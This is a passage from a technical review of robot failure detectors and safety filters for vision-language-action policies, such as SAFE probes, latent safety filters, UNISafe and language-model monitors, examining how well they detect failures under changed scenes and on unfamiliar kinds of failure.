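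Small samples may explain part of this result. The SAFE probe for the real π0 policy had 44 source attempts to learn from and at most 14 successful ones for setting its threshold. The policy was also weak, and had never succeeded on this setup before fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations.

OpenVLA's improvement from 0.59 to 0.80 is the largest in the table, but it is not statistically significant after correction for the 12 comparisons (p = 0.026 before). The gains for the other three policies are significant. These tests compare results across seeds, so they are evidence that the gain would recur with another training run, but not that it would recur in another kitchen.

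### Retraining or recalibrating

Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried the two halves of SAFECAST separately. One version used the contrast sets only to train the probe. The other used them only to set the threshold, which gives some indication of how much of the loss a better threshold can recover.

| Policy | SAFE | Contrast sets in training only | Contrast sets in calibration only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
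| π0, simulation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| π0, real arm | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Recalibration alone achieved most of the gain in area for three of the four policies. Retraining alone did nearly as well for two of those three, so the gains don't clearly point to a shifted threshold. For π0 on the real arm, recalibration helped more on area, but retraining helped far more on F1, raising it from 0.41 to 0.58, while recalibration raised it to 0.45.

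The area also separates the two causes poorly. Recalibrating a single fixed threshold can't change how a probe ranks attempts, so an ordinary AUROC would stay the same. But SAFE's threshold varies over the course of an attempt, and new calibration data can change its shape as well as its height. Recalibration also changes which false alarm rates the nine levels cover, and the area changes with them.

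The extra recordings may have helped simply by adding more training data. For π0 in simulation, the source training data held 436 successes and 16 failures, and the contrast sets offered another 15 failures. None of the four versions adds the same number of attempts from unchanged scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from varying the scenes.

Adding visual variety did not always help. In further simulations, the experimenters made contrast sets with warm dim, bright bluish or near-dark lighting, and with red, blue or marble tabletops. Probes using these sets generally did worse than probes using distractor objects and reworded instructions, except on the area measure for π0. Pooling several kinds of lighting or several tabletops did at least as well as using one. The number of training updates stayed the same as the pool grew, which may have limited the benefit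 of larger pools. LIBERO-Plus also mixes many kinds of change, so a probe's improvement on marble tabletops might not be noticeable in its results.

Simulation may make failures easier to collect. On the real arm, a π0 probe trained only on simulated attempts, with its threshold set using real contrast attempts, had an area of 0.41. A probe trained on real attempts had 0.23. However, the simulated data were far more plentiful, and chance could explain both areas.

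Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still degrade under changes that the contrast sets don't cover, and that their method does not restore the formal guarantee of conformal prediction. An engineer could use the method to prepare the lentil detector for the marble counter, but only if they anticipated that the counter might be marble.

### From a covered image to a jittery camera

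In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe under one visual change and tested it under another. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 attempts per task in each condition. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a linear probe to activations from one layer of OpenVLA, so that it would give high scores to the steps shortly before a failure.

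In failed attempts with the black rectangle, the probe ranked steps in the final stretch before failure above other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. On failures under camera jitter, which shifts the image and fills the exposed edge with black, its AUROC was 0.689. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so most of the steps that the probe ranked as dangerous under jitter were not close to a failure.

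The fall from 0.972 to 0.689 probably overstates the loss caused by the new visual change. The attempts used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the 0.972 may be partly due to that overlap. Nobody knows what the probe would have scored on fresh attempts under the black rectangle.

The score of 0.689 is better than chance, so the probe had learned something beyond the rectangle itself. Mahato and Ren point out that it may still have learned the wrong thing, such as general image degradation or progress through the task. Progress is a plausible cue, like elapsed time in the lentil recordings, because the failure time in their data is sometimes only when the attempt ran out of time.

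The policy never failed in 100 attempts under a colour shift, so this test could not measure recall. Measuring recall requires some failures, and the mildest visual changes may cause none.

A separate calibration check shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still be far from a usable alarm. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean attempts, the probe issued 3.32 warnings per clean attempt, so a robot that paused at each warning would stop about three times per lift. Warnings were active for only 2.6% of the steps, but an attempt has many steps, so even a low rate per step interrupts nearly every attempt. The change of scene can't be responsible, because the images were unaltered and the threshold came from the same attempts.

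Other signals may hold up better. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested an uncertainty score on 12 sets of altered simulated tasks and reports an average AUROC of 0.866. The score came second among the methods compared under changes of environment, the closest match to a changed scene. A simpler score based on sampling several actions averaged 0.814. In Mahato and Ren's test, a similar measure of disagreement between actions was at chance (0.496). The tests measure different things, since Mahato and Ren's score ranks steps within failed attempts, and a signal can help to tell failed attempts from successful ones without indicating when the failed ones went wrong.

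### New bags and a black cloth

The best evidence that a detector can ignore the background comes from tests of the latent safety filter. Its training data showed only red Skittles bags on a wooden tabletop. Nakamura and colleagues tested it with green and purple bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth.

They replayed one recorded motion known to cause a spill, starting each time with the bag in the same position, and let the filter intervene. No candy spilled in the tests with either new bag or with the black cloth. The filter also stepped in at similar points in the motion each time, whereas a filter that treated every black cloth as dangerous would prevent spills by blocking every motion.

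The result was different for bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer than Skittles bags and have a papery texture, and some of which held heavier candy. The filter failed to prevent spills with the Classic and Peanut varieties, although with the Classic bag it began to intervene before the candy fell. It may have detected the danger correctly but mispredicted how the bag would move.

Nakamura and colleagues' world model uses DINOv2, a pretrained image network, as its encoder. To explain both results, they hypothesise that DINOv2 gives similar features to bags that differ only in colour, and that the part of the model that predicts motion had seen too little data to cope with a stiffer bag. No experiment compared DINOv2 with an encoder trained from scratch, so the role of pretraining is untested. Pretraining did not protect the camera-trap or Waterbirds classifiers against changes of background.

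The evidence is also thin, because the paper shows the outcome for each condition but gives no success rates. In the familiar scene, the filter still let at least one Skittle fall in 4 of 15 attempts with a poor policy. If it worked equally often in the new conditions, it would succeed three times in a row about 39% of the time. The project page also describes a more serious failure when neither camera could see the open end of the bag, so a new camera position might do more harm than a new cloth.

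The test was also easy, because safe lifts and spills had happened on the same table in training. The result with the black cloth shows that a detector can still work against an unfamiliar background, but not that it would ignore a background that appeared in most of its training hazards.

### Colours and lighting in ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) also reports encouraging results. During training, a learned safety critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm. Where the critic's value is high enough, the policy learns to complete its task, and elsewhere it learns to get back to safety. Tayal and Nambi tested the finished policies in simulation with obstacle or scene colours and lighting that had not appeared in training. The next table gives the average safety cost per attempt, where lower is better, for ShieldVLA and an earlier method, SafeVLA.

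| Task | SafeVLA, familiar scene | SafeVLA, new colour and lighting | ShieldVLA, familiar scene | ShieldVLA, new colour and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 14.6 | 22.7 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 3.27 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| Fetching an object | 8.98 | 12.66 | 5.50 | 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had the lower safety cost in every condition, and in household navigation its cost fell when the scene changed. On the TurtleBot, however, the combined change raised the cost of both methods by about 55%, so ShieldVLA's advantage there came from its lower cost before the change.

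These figures measure the policy, not the detector. The critic shapes the policy during training, and the robot then runs without the critic. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious when the image is unfamiliar, so that its gate "fires earlier". This doesn't fit their own design, because the gate isn't used after training. The results suggest that a policy can learn safer behaviour from a critic without becoming very sensitive to colour, but they don't show how well the critic itself would recognise danger in the new scenes.

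### Which experiments can separate the causes

A misplaced threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.689 in the jitter test, because AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is. But the policy chose new actions on the jittered images and may have failed differently than it did under the black rectangle, so the test can't show whether the detector lost a cue or faced a new pattern of failure.

The SAFECAST experiments have the same difficulty, because the policy also ran again in each changed scene. The simulated π0 policy failed in 3.5% of the source attempts used for training and in 36% of the test attempts. Many of the extra failures may have looked different from the 16 used to train the SAFE probe. Results from the calibration-only version can show that a better threshold helps, but not why the scores changed.

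Threshold problems are probably common. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limits on missed failures and false alarms still held when the robot faced unseen tasks. The limits held in up to 86% of runs with the paper's own probe and in at most 21% with the comparison methods. New tasks are a larger change than a new background, so the limits may hold more often when only the scene changes.

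*VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one component to classify the change in the initial image into one of seven known types and another to predict whether the attempt will fail. This would help an operator investigate an alarm that sounds only under changed lighting, but the operator could not tell from the lighting label whether the detector, its threshold or the policy was at fault.

Only the Skittles replay used the same proposed motion every time, so a change in the policy's behaviour could not explain a difference between the red bag and the others. But the replay did not include a background that predicted failure in the training data.

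None of these experiments deliberately introduced such a background, so none can show that a detector failed because it relied on one. In the lentil kitchen, engineers could test for this by training the detector on the biased recordings from the dark and pale tables, then replaying the same safe and unsafe motions at both. If the same spill scored lower at the pale table, a change in the arm's motion could not be the reason. Comparing that drop with the drop for safe lifts would show whether a new threshold could fix the problem. For a SAFE probe, the engineers would also have to run the new images through the policy and ignore its output actions, because the probe uses the policy's activations as input.

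## Does a failure detector recognise new kinds of failure?

A failure detector can recognise a new kind of failure if that failure changes features the detector already uses. How often this happens is largely unknown, because most published tests put familiar kinds of failure into new layouts, tasks or datasets. For example, such tests could show whether a detector trained on spilled lentils would catch spilled rice, but much less about whether it would react when the robot arm's elbow knocks a glass off the table.

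### Familiar lava in new layouts

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether agents avoid a familiar danger in new layouts. Their first environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal cell. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching the lava, and the game ended when it did either or after 50 steps. A standard agent, which used a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action, still walked into the lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000 others.

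Kenton and colleagues then added a classifier like the Blocker described earlier, but they labelled each action by whether it had ended in lava rather than whether a person had blocked it. When the classifier rejected an action in a new layout, the program tried the agent's next-best action. If the classifier rejected every action, the game ended.

The classifier reduced lava deaths in new layouts. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent reached the goal less often with the classifier than without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the classifier raised too many false alarms, which ended some games early. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks also reduced deaths. In one layout, a single network's estimates would have led the agent into the lava, but the average of the nine favoured a safe move.

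The lava looked the same and had the same effect in training and testing, so the experiment presented a familiar hazard in a new arrangement, which was still hard for the standard agent. In the Road Runner game described earlier, the classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained missed deaths in states unlike its training frames.

### Hazards that begin many steps earlier

The results were worse in CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must reach a coin at the right-hand end of a level. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except the lava. They trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, ranging from 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents, by majority vote or by averaging their outputs, did not significantly reduce deaths on new levels.

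They suspect that timing explains the difference. Deaths in the grid are locally avoidable because they come one step after the mistake. In CoinRun, the agent jumps, can't change course in the air, and lands in the lava a few steps later. Suppose the fall takes eight steps. A classifier trained to recognise the step just before death learns about the end of the fall, but blocking an action would have helped only at take-off, seven steps earlier. To flag the take-off, the classifier would have to predict where the jump will end, which depends on the positions of the ledges and the lava in that level.

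Kenton and colleagues therefore tried a different use for the five agents, which was to decide when to call a human. Each agent estimates the value of the current state. If μ is the mean of the five estimates and σ is their standard deviation, the alarm score is

U = αμ + βσ

where α and β are adjustable weights. They tested the score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on only 10 levels, including the disagreement σ gave better predictions of a death on the next step than using μ alone. The benefit shrank when the task was to predict a death within ten steps, and also when the agents had trained on more levels. The most predictable deaths were therefore the imminent ones, and by then the agent is usually in the air and a human can do nothing.

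The same difference in timing matters for new kinds of failure, because a new failure may end like an old one but begin differently. Suppose all the recorded spills came from tilting, and then a bag of lentils tears along its seam. The classifier ℓ in a latent safety filter may well flag the loose lentils on the table. The filter's value function V is supposed to give an earlier warning, but it depends on the world model's predictions. If the world model has never learned that a stretched seam can tear, V stays positive until the lentils fall, which is too late for the filter to prevent the spill.

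### New tasks

The *SAFE* experiments tested failure probes on tasks left out of their training data. In the simulated LIBERO tests, the probe was trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) later retested the method with three training tasks and seven unseen ones. The next table gives the AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones, using the version of the probe that scores each step separately.

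| Policy and simulator | *SAFE*, seen tasks | *SAFE*, unseen tasks | Retest, seen tasks | Retest, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.545 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.683 | 0.695 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.784 | 0.677 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | – | – |
| Average of the tests run | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.690 | 0.639 |

In the original tests, the probe's average score was only about three points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. The best comparison method averaged 0.739 on unseen tasks. Elapsed time can't explain these scores, because *SAFE* scored all attempts at a task over the same length of time.

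The probe did worse on unseen tasks in the retest for all three policies. Having fewer training tasks probably contributed, but the probe was also trained on less than half as many attempts, and the recordings were new. The retest therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from having fewer tasks.

A usable alarm also needs a threshold. *SAFE* set its thresholds on seen tasks and applied them to unseen ones. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level in two of five benchmarks and exceeded it in the other three. *ReAP* (2026), which presents another failure monitor for OpenVLA, set its thresholds using some attempts at the unseen tasks. Even so, its balanced accuracy on three unseen tasks was only 0.677, and the other methods it tested scored close to that. Balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm, so chance is 0.5.

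No method in *SAFE* reached an AUROC above about 0.64 on held-out tasks with the real arm, where each task had 30 successes and 30 failures.

The difference between simulation and the real arm suggests that detection depends heavily on the kind of failure. In LIBERO, π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements until the arm left the camera's view, which fits the single cluster of failures in the plot described earlier. On the real arm, features from failed and successful attempts were mixed together in the same kind of plot. *SAFE* hypothesises that this is because the real tasks were more varied and their failures had no common meaning.

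If that is right, the good simulated scores came partly from policies failing on new tasks in the same way as on old ones. Ma and colleagues studied three policies and found that π0 tended to repeat unsuccessful grasps, π0-FAST to swing the arm about, and OpenVLA to stop moving. So when OpenVLA fails on a new task, the probe may only have to detect the same motionless arm, not a new kind of failure.

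### When a failure looks calmer than a success

One of the comparisons by Ma and colleagues comes closer to testing a new kind of failure, although they designed it for another purpose. To reduce the need for human labels, they computed a danger score from the policy's planned actions. The score combines the size of the actions with the disagreement between one plan and the next. They then trained a small network to predict this score from the policy's internal features, without any human labels for failure. Its AUROC on unseen tasks varied with the policy:

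| Policy | Common failure | AUROC, whole attempts | AUROC, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Swinging the arm | 0.737 | 0.733 |
| OpenVLA | Standing still | 0.382 | 0.613 |
| π0 | Repeating failed grasps | 0.304 | 0.307 |

The network did well on the policy whose failures involve large, erratic movements. For π0 it did much worse than chance, usually ranking a failed attempt as safer than a successful one. This is likely because repeated grasps produce similar plans from one step to the next, so the danger score stays low. OpenVLA's results only partly fit this explanation, since the network was below chance on whole attempts but above chance on single steps.

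The π0 result shows that a detector can do worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) on unfamiliar failures. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in that case, because most of the extra alarms are for successful attempts. Labels for the relevant failures did help. After Ma and colleagues marked the failing steps in a small number of attempts and trained the network further, its AUROC for whole π0 attempts rose to 0.818, though for OpenVLA it rose only to 0.503.

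Combining different signals may cover more kinds of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested two signals, LLMD and ACC, and found that each worked well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across tasks. LLMD was better at catching policies that retried an action endlessly or fell back on default movements unrelated to the scene. ACC was more accurate overall but slower. The combination still misses failures that affect neither signal.

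A direct test would leave a whole kind of failure out of training. In the lentil kitchen, the engineers could record spills, missed grasps, stalled movements and knocked glasses at the same table. They would train a detector on three of these and measure its recall on the fourth, with the threshold set to give a fixed false alarm rate on safe attempts in that scene. They would repeat this with each kind left out in turn. A second detector, trained on all four kinds but the same total number of failures, would show whether low recall came from the missing examples or from a failure that is hard to detect even with examples.

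*SAFE*, *FailureSpot* and *ReAP* divide their data by task rather than by kind of failure. Ma and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of failure in their recordings, so researchers could sort the failed attempts by kind and test a detector on a kind it was not trained on, without running a robot again.

### Crashes from another dataset

Another approach is to give a general-purpose model a written list of ways the system fails. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, built such lists automatically. A vision-language model wrote an explanation for each recorded failure, and a language model grouped the explanations into named categories, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes. At run time, the monitor used the list and recent images to predict whether a failure was coming.

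The driving experiments used dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers as a substitute for the failure logs of automated vehicles. The monitors were tested on 200 videos from the same source and 200 from a separate crash dataset. The indoor navigation experiments used 326 simulated robot runs in familiar surroundings and 300 in a different building. The next table gives F1 scores. The supervised classifiers learned from labelled videos or robot runs, while the anomaly monitor received written examples of normal and abnormal scenes instead of a list of failures.

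| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, unfamiliar | Indoor, familiar | Indoor, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 65.3% | 25.2% | 78.8% | 22.4% |
| Language-model anomaly monitor | 12.3% | 49.7% | 40.0% | 27.2% |
| Language-model monitor, no list | 54.1% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 40.5% |
| Language-model monitor with list | 71.4% | 77.9% | 77.2% | 50.0% |

Both supervised classifiers lost most of their F1 score on unfamiliar data. F1 depends on the share of cases that are failures, so scores on familiar and unfamiliar data are not strictly comparable. All three language-model monitors scored higher on the unfamiliar driving videos, which suggests that those videos were easier or contained more crashes and makes the supervised classifier's fall there more striking. If half of the unfamiliar videos showed crashes, and the classifier's alarms were at least as precise as random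 ones, its F1 of 25.2% would mean that it caught only 14–17% of the crashes.

On the same assumption, flagging every video would give an F1 of 67%, so the monitor without a list would do only slightly better than that. The list added 8.3 points on the unfamiliar driving videos and 9.5 in the unfamiliar building. In driving, the list accounted for less than a fifth of the monitor's 52.7-point lead over the supervised classifier. The monitor used o4-mini, which is much older than current models, so a newer model might score higher.

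The second set of videos came from a different source, but it probably contained many of the same kinds of crash. The categories found in the first set closely match a crash typology that the US Department of Transportation had already published, which suggests that road crashes fall into recurring types. The indoor demonstration also involved a known type of failure. The monitor stopped the robot from driving into a glass door after recognising that the door resembled a listed failure. To test the monitor on a new kind of crash, an experimenter could delete one category from the list, such as unsafe lane changes, and measure recall on the videos in that category. The monitor might still catch these crashes using its general knowledge, or it might miss them because the remaining categories direct it towards other hazards.

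Further evidence suggests that training a model specifically on robot failures can narrow what it recognises. *FailBench* (2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve real-world and two simulated. Every model fine-tuned for robot failure detection scored below all the general-purpose models except the smallest. In all five direct comparisons, the fine-tuned model did worse than the model it started from. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models to explain failures on a real robot arm. A general-purpose model agreed with the expert's explanation in 55% of cases, against 46.5% and 13.3% for two models fine-tuned on robot manipulation.

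The breadth of the failure data seems to matter. *Guardian* (2025) fine-tuned one vision-language model on different collections of failures. Training on simulated failures alone improved results in simulation, but the improvement carried over weakly to real robots. Training on both simulated and real failures improved results on three datasets outside the training collection. So fine-tuning does not always narrow a detector, but when it does, designers who test only on the kind of data they trained on may not notice. In both *FailBench* and *Guardian*, data from a new source can differ in robot, camera and task as well as in the failures, and the overall scores don't separate the effects of these differences.

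### Specifying a new hazard with an image

A person can also tell a latent safety filter what a new failure looks like. As mentioned earlier, *AnySafe* accepts an image of what to avoid, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of the table. The encoder turns this image into a latent state z_c. A small network P, called a projector, then maps both z_c and the robot's current latent state z into a space where similarity is meant to reflect closeness to failure. The filter treats the current state as a failure if

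sim(P(z), P(z_c)) ≥ τ

where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and τ is a threshold calibrated on pairs of images labelled as similar.

In the hardware test, a person guided a real arm as it swept chocolates across a table. To compare with *AnySafe*, the researchers trained three ordinary latent safety filters, each with its own fixed forbidden region. They then replayed a sweep through the regions and gave *AnySafe* an image of a forbidden area between two of those regions. *AnySafe* marked that area as unsafe, while all three fixed filters treated it as safe because it wasn't marked as forbidden in their labels.

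The new constraint was still close to what *AnySafe* had learned. The projector's training labels came from the positions of objects in the image, and the new image showed the same objects at a position between two familiar ones. *AnySafe* states that it can adapt only to images seen during the world model's training, and leaves constraints outside those data as an open problem. An image of a broken glass might therefore not help if no glass had broken in the recordings. Someone also has to think of the hazard before it happens.

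In simulation, the projector made the filter more accurate. A car moving at constant speed had to avoid a region specified by an image. The filter's balanced accuracy was 0.942 with the projector and 0.755 when it compared raw latent states directly. The published error rates make sense only if safe states are the positive class, so the raw version seems to have accepted about 48% of unsafe states, compared with 8% for the version with the projector. Similarity in a world model's latent space is therefore a poor measure of how similarly dangerous two states are, even when the latent state contains the relevant information.

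### What makes transfer possible

Transfer is most plausible when a new failure shares its core feature with the old ones. A detector that responds to loose lentils may also respond to loose rice if the encoder represents both as small grains scattered on a surface. *FailSafe* (2025) trained a vision-language model to help a robot policy recover from failures. Performance improved by 17.4% on average across three tasks with unfamiliar objects, such as a sphere and a charger. On a robot arm absent from training, success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%. *FailSafe* attributes the transfer to failure patterns that are common to many manipulation tasks. These results measure recovery, not detection rates, but recovery would be difficult without some recognition of what had gone wrong.

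A simple linear detector shows why the shared feature matters. Let x₁ be 1 when there are loose lentils and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 when a glass has fallen. The danger score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If no glass falls in the training data, x₂ is always 0 and the examples provide no information about w₂. A ridge penalty then sets w₂ to zero, so a falling glass leaves the score unchanged even though the detector's input records it perfectly. Without the penalty, w₂ keeps its random initial value, so a falling glass could just as easily lower the score as raise it. An internal state that encodes the new failure is therefore necessary for detection but not sufficient.

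A detector can't tell safe states from unsafe ones if the encoder gives both the same internal state, as described earlier. Suppose the encoder was trained on recordings of the bag and discards everything at the edge of the table. Attempts with a fallen glass then produce the same distribution of internal states as safe attempts. Recall on fallen glasses equals the false alarm rate at every threshold, so an alarm set to flag 5% of safe attempts also catches 5% of the fallen glasses. Training the classifier more can't change this, but adding a second camera or another input might.

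The *AnySafe* experiments include a partial loss of this kind. In one variant, the value function received only the projected versions of the car's state and the constraint. The projector had learned to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading. The filter therefore received similar inputs for two cars at the same spot, even if one was driving towards the forbidden region and the other away from it. In trials that started from states where escape was possible, the filter kept the car safe 50.4% of the time, compared with 92.4% when it received the full latent state.

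A world model can also miss that an attempt is failing. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested one on 111 successful and 114 failed attempts at opening or closing drawers and doors, none of which it had trained on. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, the model's predicted chance of success separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.634. Training on a wider set of recordings raised this to 0.839. Adding drawer and door recordings helped more than training that concentrated on grasping, though it also increased the amount of data. The grasp-focused version's predicted chance of success changed the most when the experimenters altered the robot's actions, but this version was not the best at detecting real failures. A world model that responds strongly to unusual actions may therefore still miss failures.

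If an unfamiliar problem makes a policy freeze or repeat itself, a probe that reads the policy's activations may also detect that reaction without any information about the cause. This could work for a jammed drawer, but it is less likely to work for the falling glass, because the policy may continue as normal and put the lentils on the shelf. *SAFE* also trains its probes on labels that record only whether the robot completed its task. If the training data included an attempt in which the arm broke a glass but shelved the bag, the label would be "success", and training would push the danger score down.

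Collecting more failures reduces these gaps but can't close them all. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* notes that recording a large, varied set of failures can be costly and unsafe, and that the set may still lack failures that arise in new conditions.

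## Can novelty detection catch what the classifier misses?

Novelty detection can catch some hazards that a classifier misses, because it needs no examples of them. It works best when a hazard involves images or actions unlike anything in the recordings. But it can raise false alarms when a robot in a new kitchen meets unfamiliar things that are harmless, and it can miss some hazards that involve only familiar things.

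### From unfamiliar images to unfamiliar actions

Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, tested the idea on a robot that drove by camera. One network predicted collisions from the image. Another, an autoencoder, compressed each image and reconstructed it. Autoencoders reconstruct images badly when the images don't resemble the training data, so a large reconstruction error marks an image as novel. When an image was novel, the robot stopped using the collision network and switched to a cautious default behaviour. In familiar kinds of surroundings, it drove 50% faster than the cautious behaviour alone allowed.

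Slowing down is an easy precaution for some robots, but an arm holding a tilted bag of lentils will spill them however slowly it moves. The arm needs a warning before it reaches an unfamiliar state, and an action that leads away from that state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a method that provides both. It extends the latent safety filter, which uses a world model to predict the results of actions and overrides those that lead to a known failure.

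### How UNISafe works

The original filter relies on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong. Seo and colleagues showed this by simulating a car that had to avoid a round region and a rectangular one, and leaving every drive into the rectangle out of the training data. When the world model predicted such a drive, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive into the rectangle. So would a novelty detector that checked only the predicted state, because a car in a safe place looks ordinary. UNISafe therefore measures how unfamiliar the combination of the current state and the proposed action is.

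It does this with an ensemble of small networks, five of them in the robot-arm tasks. All of them learn from the same recordings to predict the next latent state, but each starts from different random weights. Where there are plenty of recordings, the networks converge on similar predictions. Where there are few, nothing in the training makes them agree. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution, so it includes an estimate of how random the outcome is. The disagreement score for a state and an action is

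u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

where H is the Rényi entropy of order 2, a measure of spread. The subtraction removes the randomness that each network already expects, such as the rolling of loose lentils. It leaves the part that comes from differences between the networks, which indicates a lack of data.

For example, suppose two networks predict the position of the bag's edge. Their predictions differ by a distance d and have the same standard deviation σ. The score then simplifies to

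u = −ln[(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2]

If d is 2 cm and σ is 1 cm, u is 0.38. If both networks predict a very random outcome, with σ at 4 cm, the same 2 cm difference gives a u of only 0.03. The variance of the two predicted positions is the same in both cases, so a score based on that variance could not distinguish ignorance from predicted randomness.

The researchers then chose a threshold ε for the score using held-out recordings, 30 of them for the real arm. For each recording, they found the value that only 10% of its steps exceeded, and they set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. A new recording of the same kind should then have at least a 90% chance of keeping 90% of its steps below ε. Like the conformal threshold in *SAFE*, ε limits false alarms on familiar data but does not guarantee recall.

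States reached with a score above ε form a second failure set. UNISafe adds it to the known failures by replacing the safety score ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if the networks disagreed too much about how the robot got there. The rest of the calculation stays the same as in the original filter, so the fallback controller learns to steer away from both sets. At run time, UNISafe overrides a proposed action if its disagreement score is above ε or if the predicted next state has a low safety value. If the fallback action also scores above ε, the robot halts so that a person can take over.

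In the lentil kitchen, UNISafe might stop the arm before its elbow hit the drinking glass, because the recordings contain no such contact and the networks' predictions of the result would probably differ. But if the encoder discards information about the glass, the networks will all predict an ordinary lift.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

One test with the simulated car used a kind of failure absent from training. The training data held 1,000 safe drives, and the car had to stay out of the strips beyond them. Seo and colleagues compared several novelty scores, each producing its own safety filter. They also raised and lowered the threshold for the disagreement score by 0.3.

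| Novelty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 93% | 5% |
| Disagreement, higher threshold | 99% | 56% |
| Disagreement, lower threshold | 85% | 3% |
| Rarity of the state and action | 98% | 12% |
| Rarity of the state alone | 99% | 44% |

The filter that used only the state accepted 44% of unsafe states, which fits the explanation that bad predictions often look ordinary. The result also depends heavily on the threshold, since raising it by 0.3 let in more than half of the unsafe states.

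In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions. The table gives the share of attempts with each outcome and the average share of actions that the filter overrode.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
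| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a variance-based score | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with the original filter, but more of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts than successes. It also overrode five times as many actions. The variance-based version had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. The filter trained only on successes treated every failure as unfamiliar and did little better than the original, so failure labels still seem useful. But that filter was also trained on half as many recordings, which may explain part of the difference.

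Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real Franka arm that had to take a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data held 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had previously toppled the tower. It fell in 41 of the replays with the original filter and in 4 with UNISafe, even though they had raised the original filter's safety margin to make it intervene earlier.

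Every replayed sequence was dangerous, so the Jenga figures don't measure false alarms. In a separate demonstration, a person operating the arm could still do the careful tilting the task requires. The training data also included falling towers, though not the sequence of actions that made them fall in this test, so the result concerns a known hazard reached in a new way. Only the car test resembles the example of the glass, which nobody recorded.

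### When the unfamiliar is harmless

A marble counter is unfamiliar to the lentil robot but doesn't make a lift more dangerous. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measured how such changes affect a novelty detector. In their simulation, two mobile robots had to close a box. The robots still succeeded in 41% of attempts when the researchers changed the box's size and proportions.

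Three of the detectors compared image features with those from earlier successful attempts. In familiar scenes, they correctly raised no alarm in 95–98% of successful attempts. With the changed boxes, they raised an alarm in every attempt, successful or not, so their perfect recall there does not show that they can recognize failures. Two of the three used features from the pretrained networks CLIP and ResNet, so general pretraining did not prevent these false alarms.

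Agia and colleagues' own detector, Sentinel, instead monitors the policy's actions. The policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and then plans again. Consecutive plans overlap in time, so a component called STAC can compare them and add up the differences over the attempt. A policy that keeps changing its plan is probably failing. With the changed boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 93% of successes.

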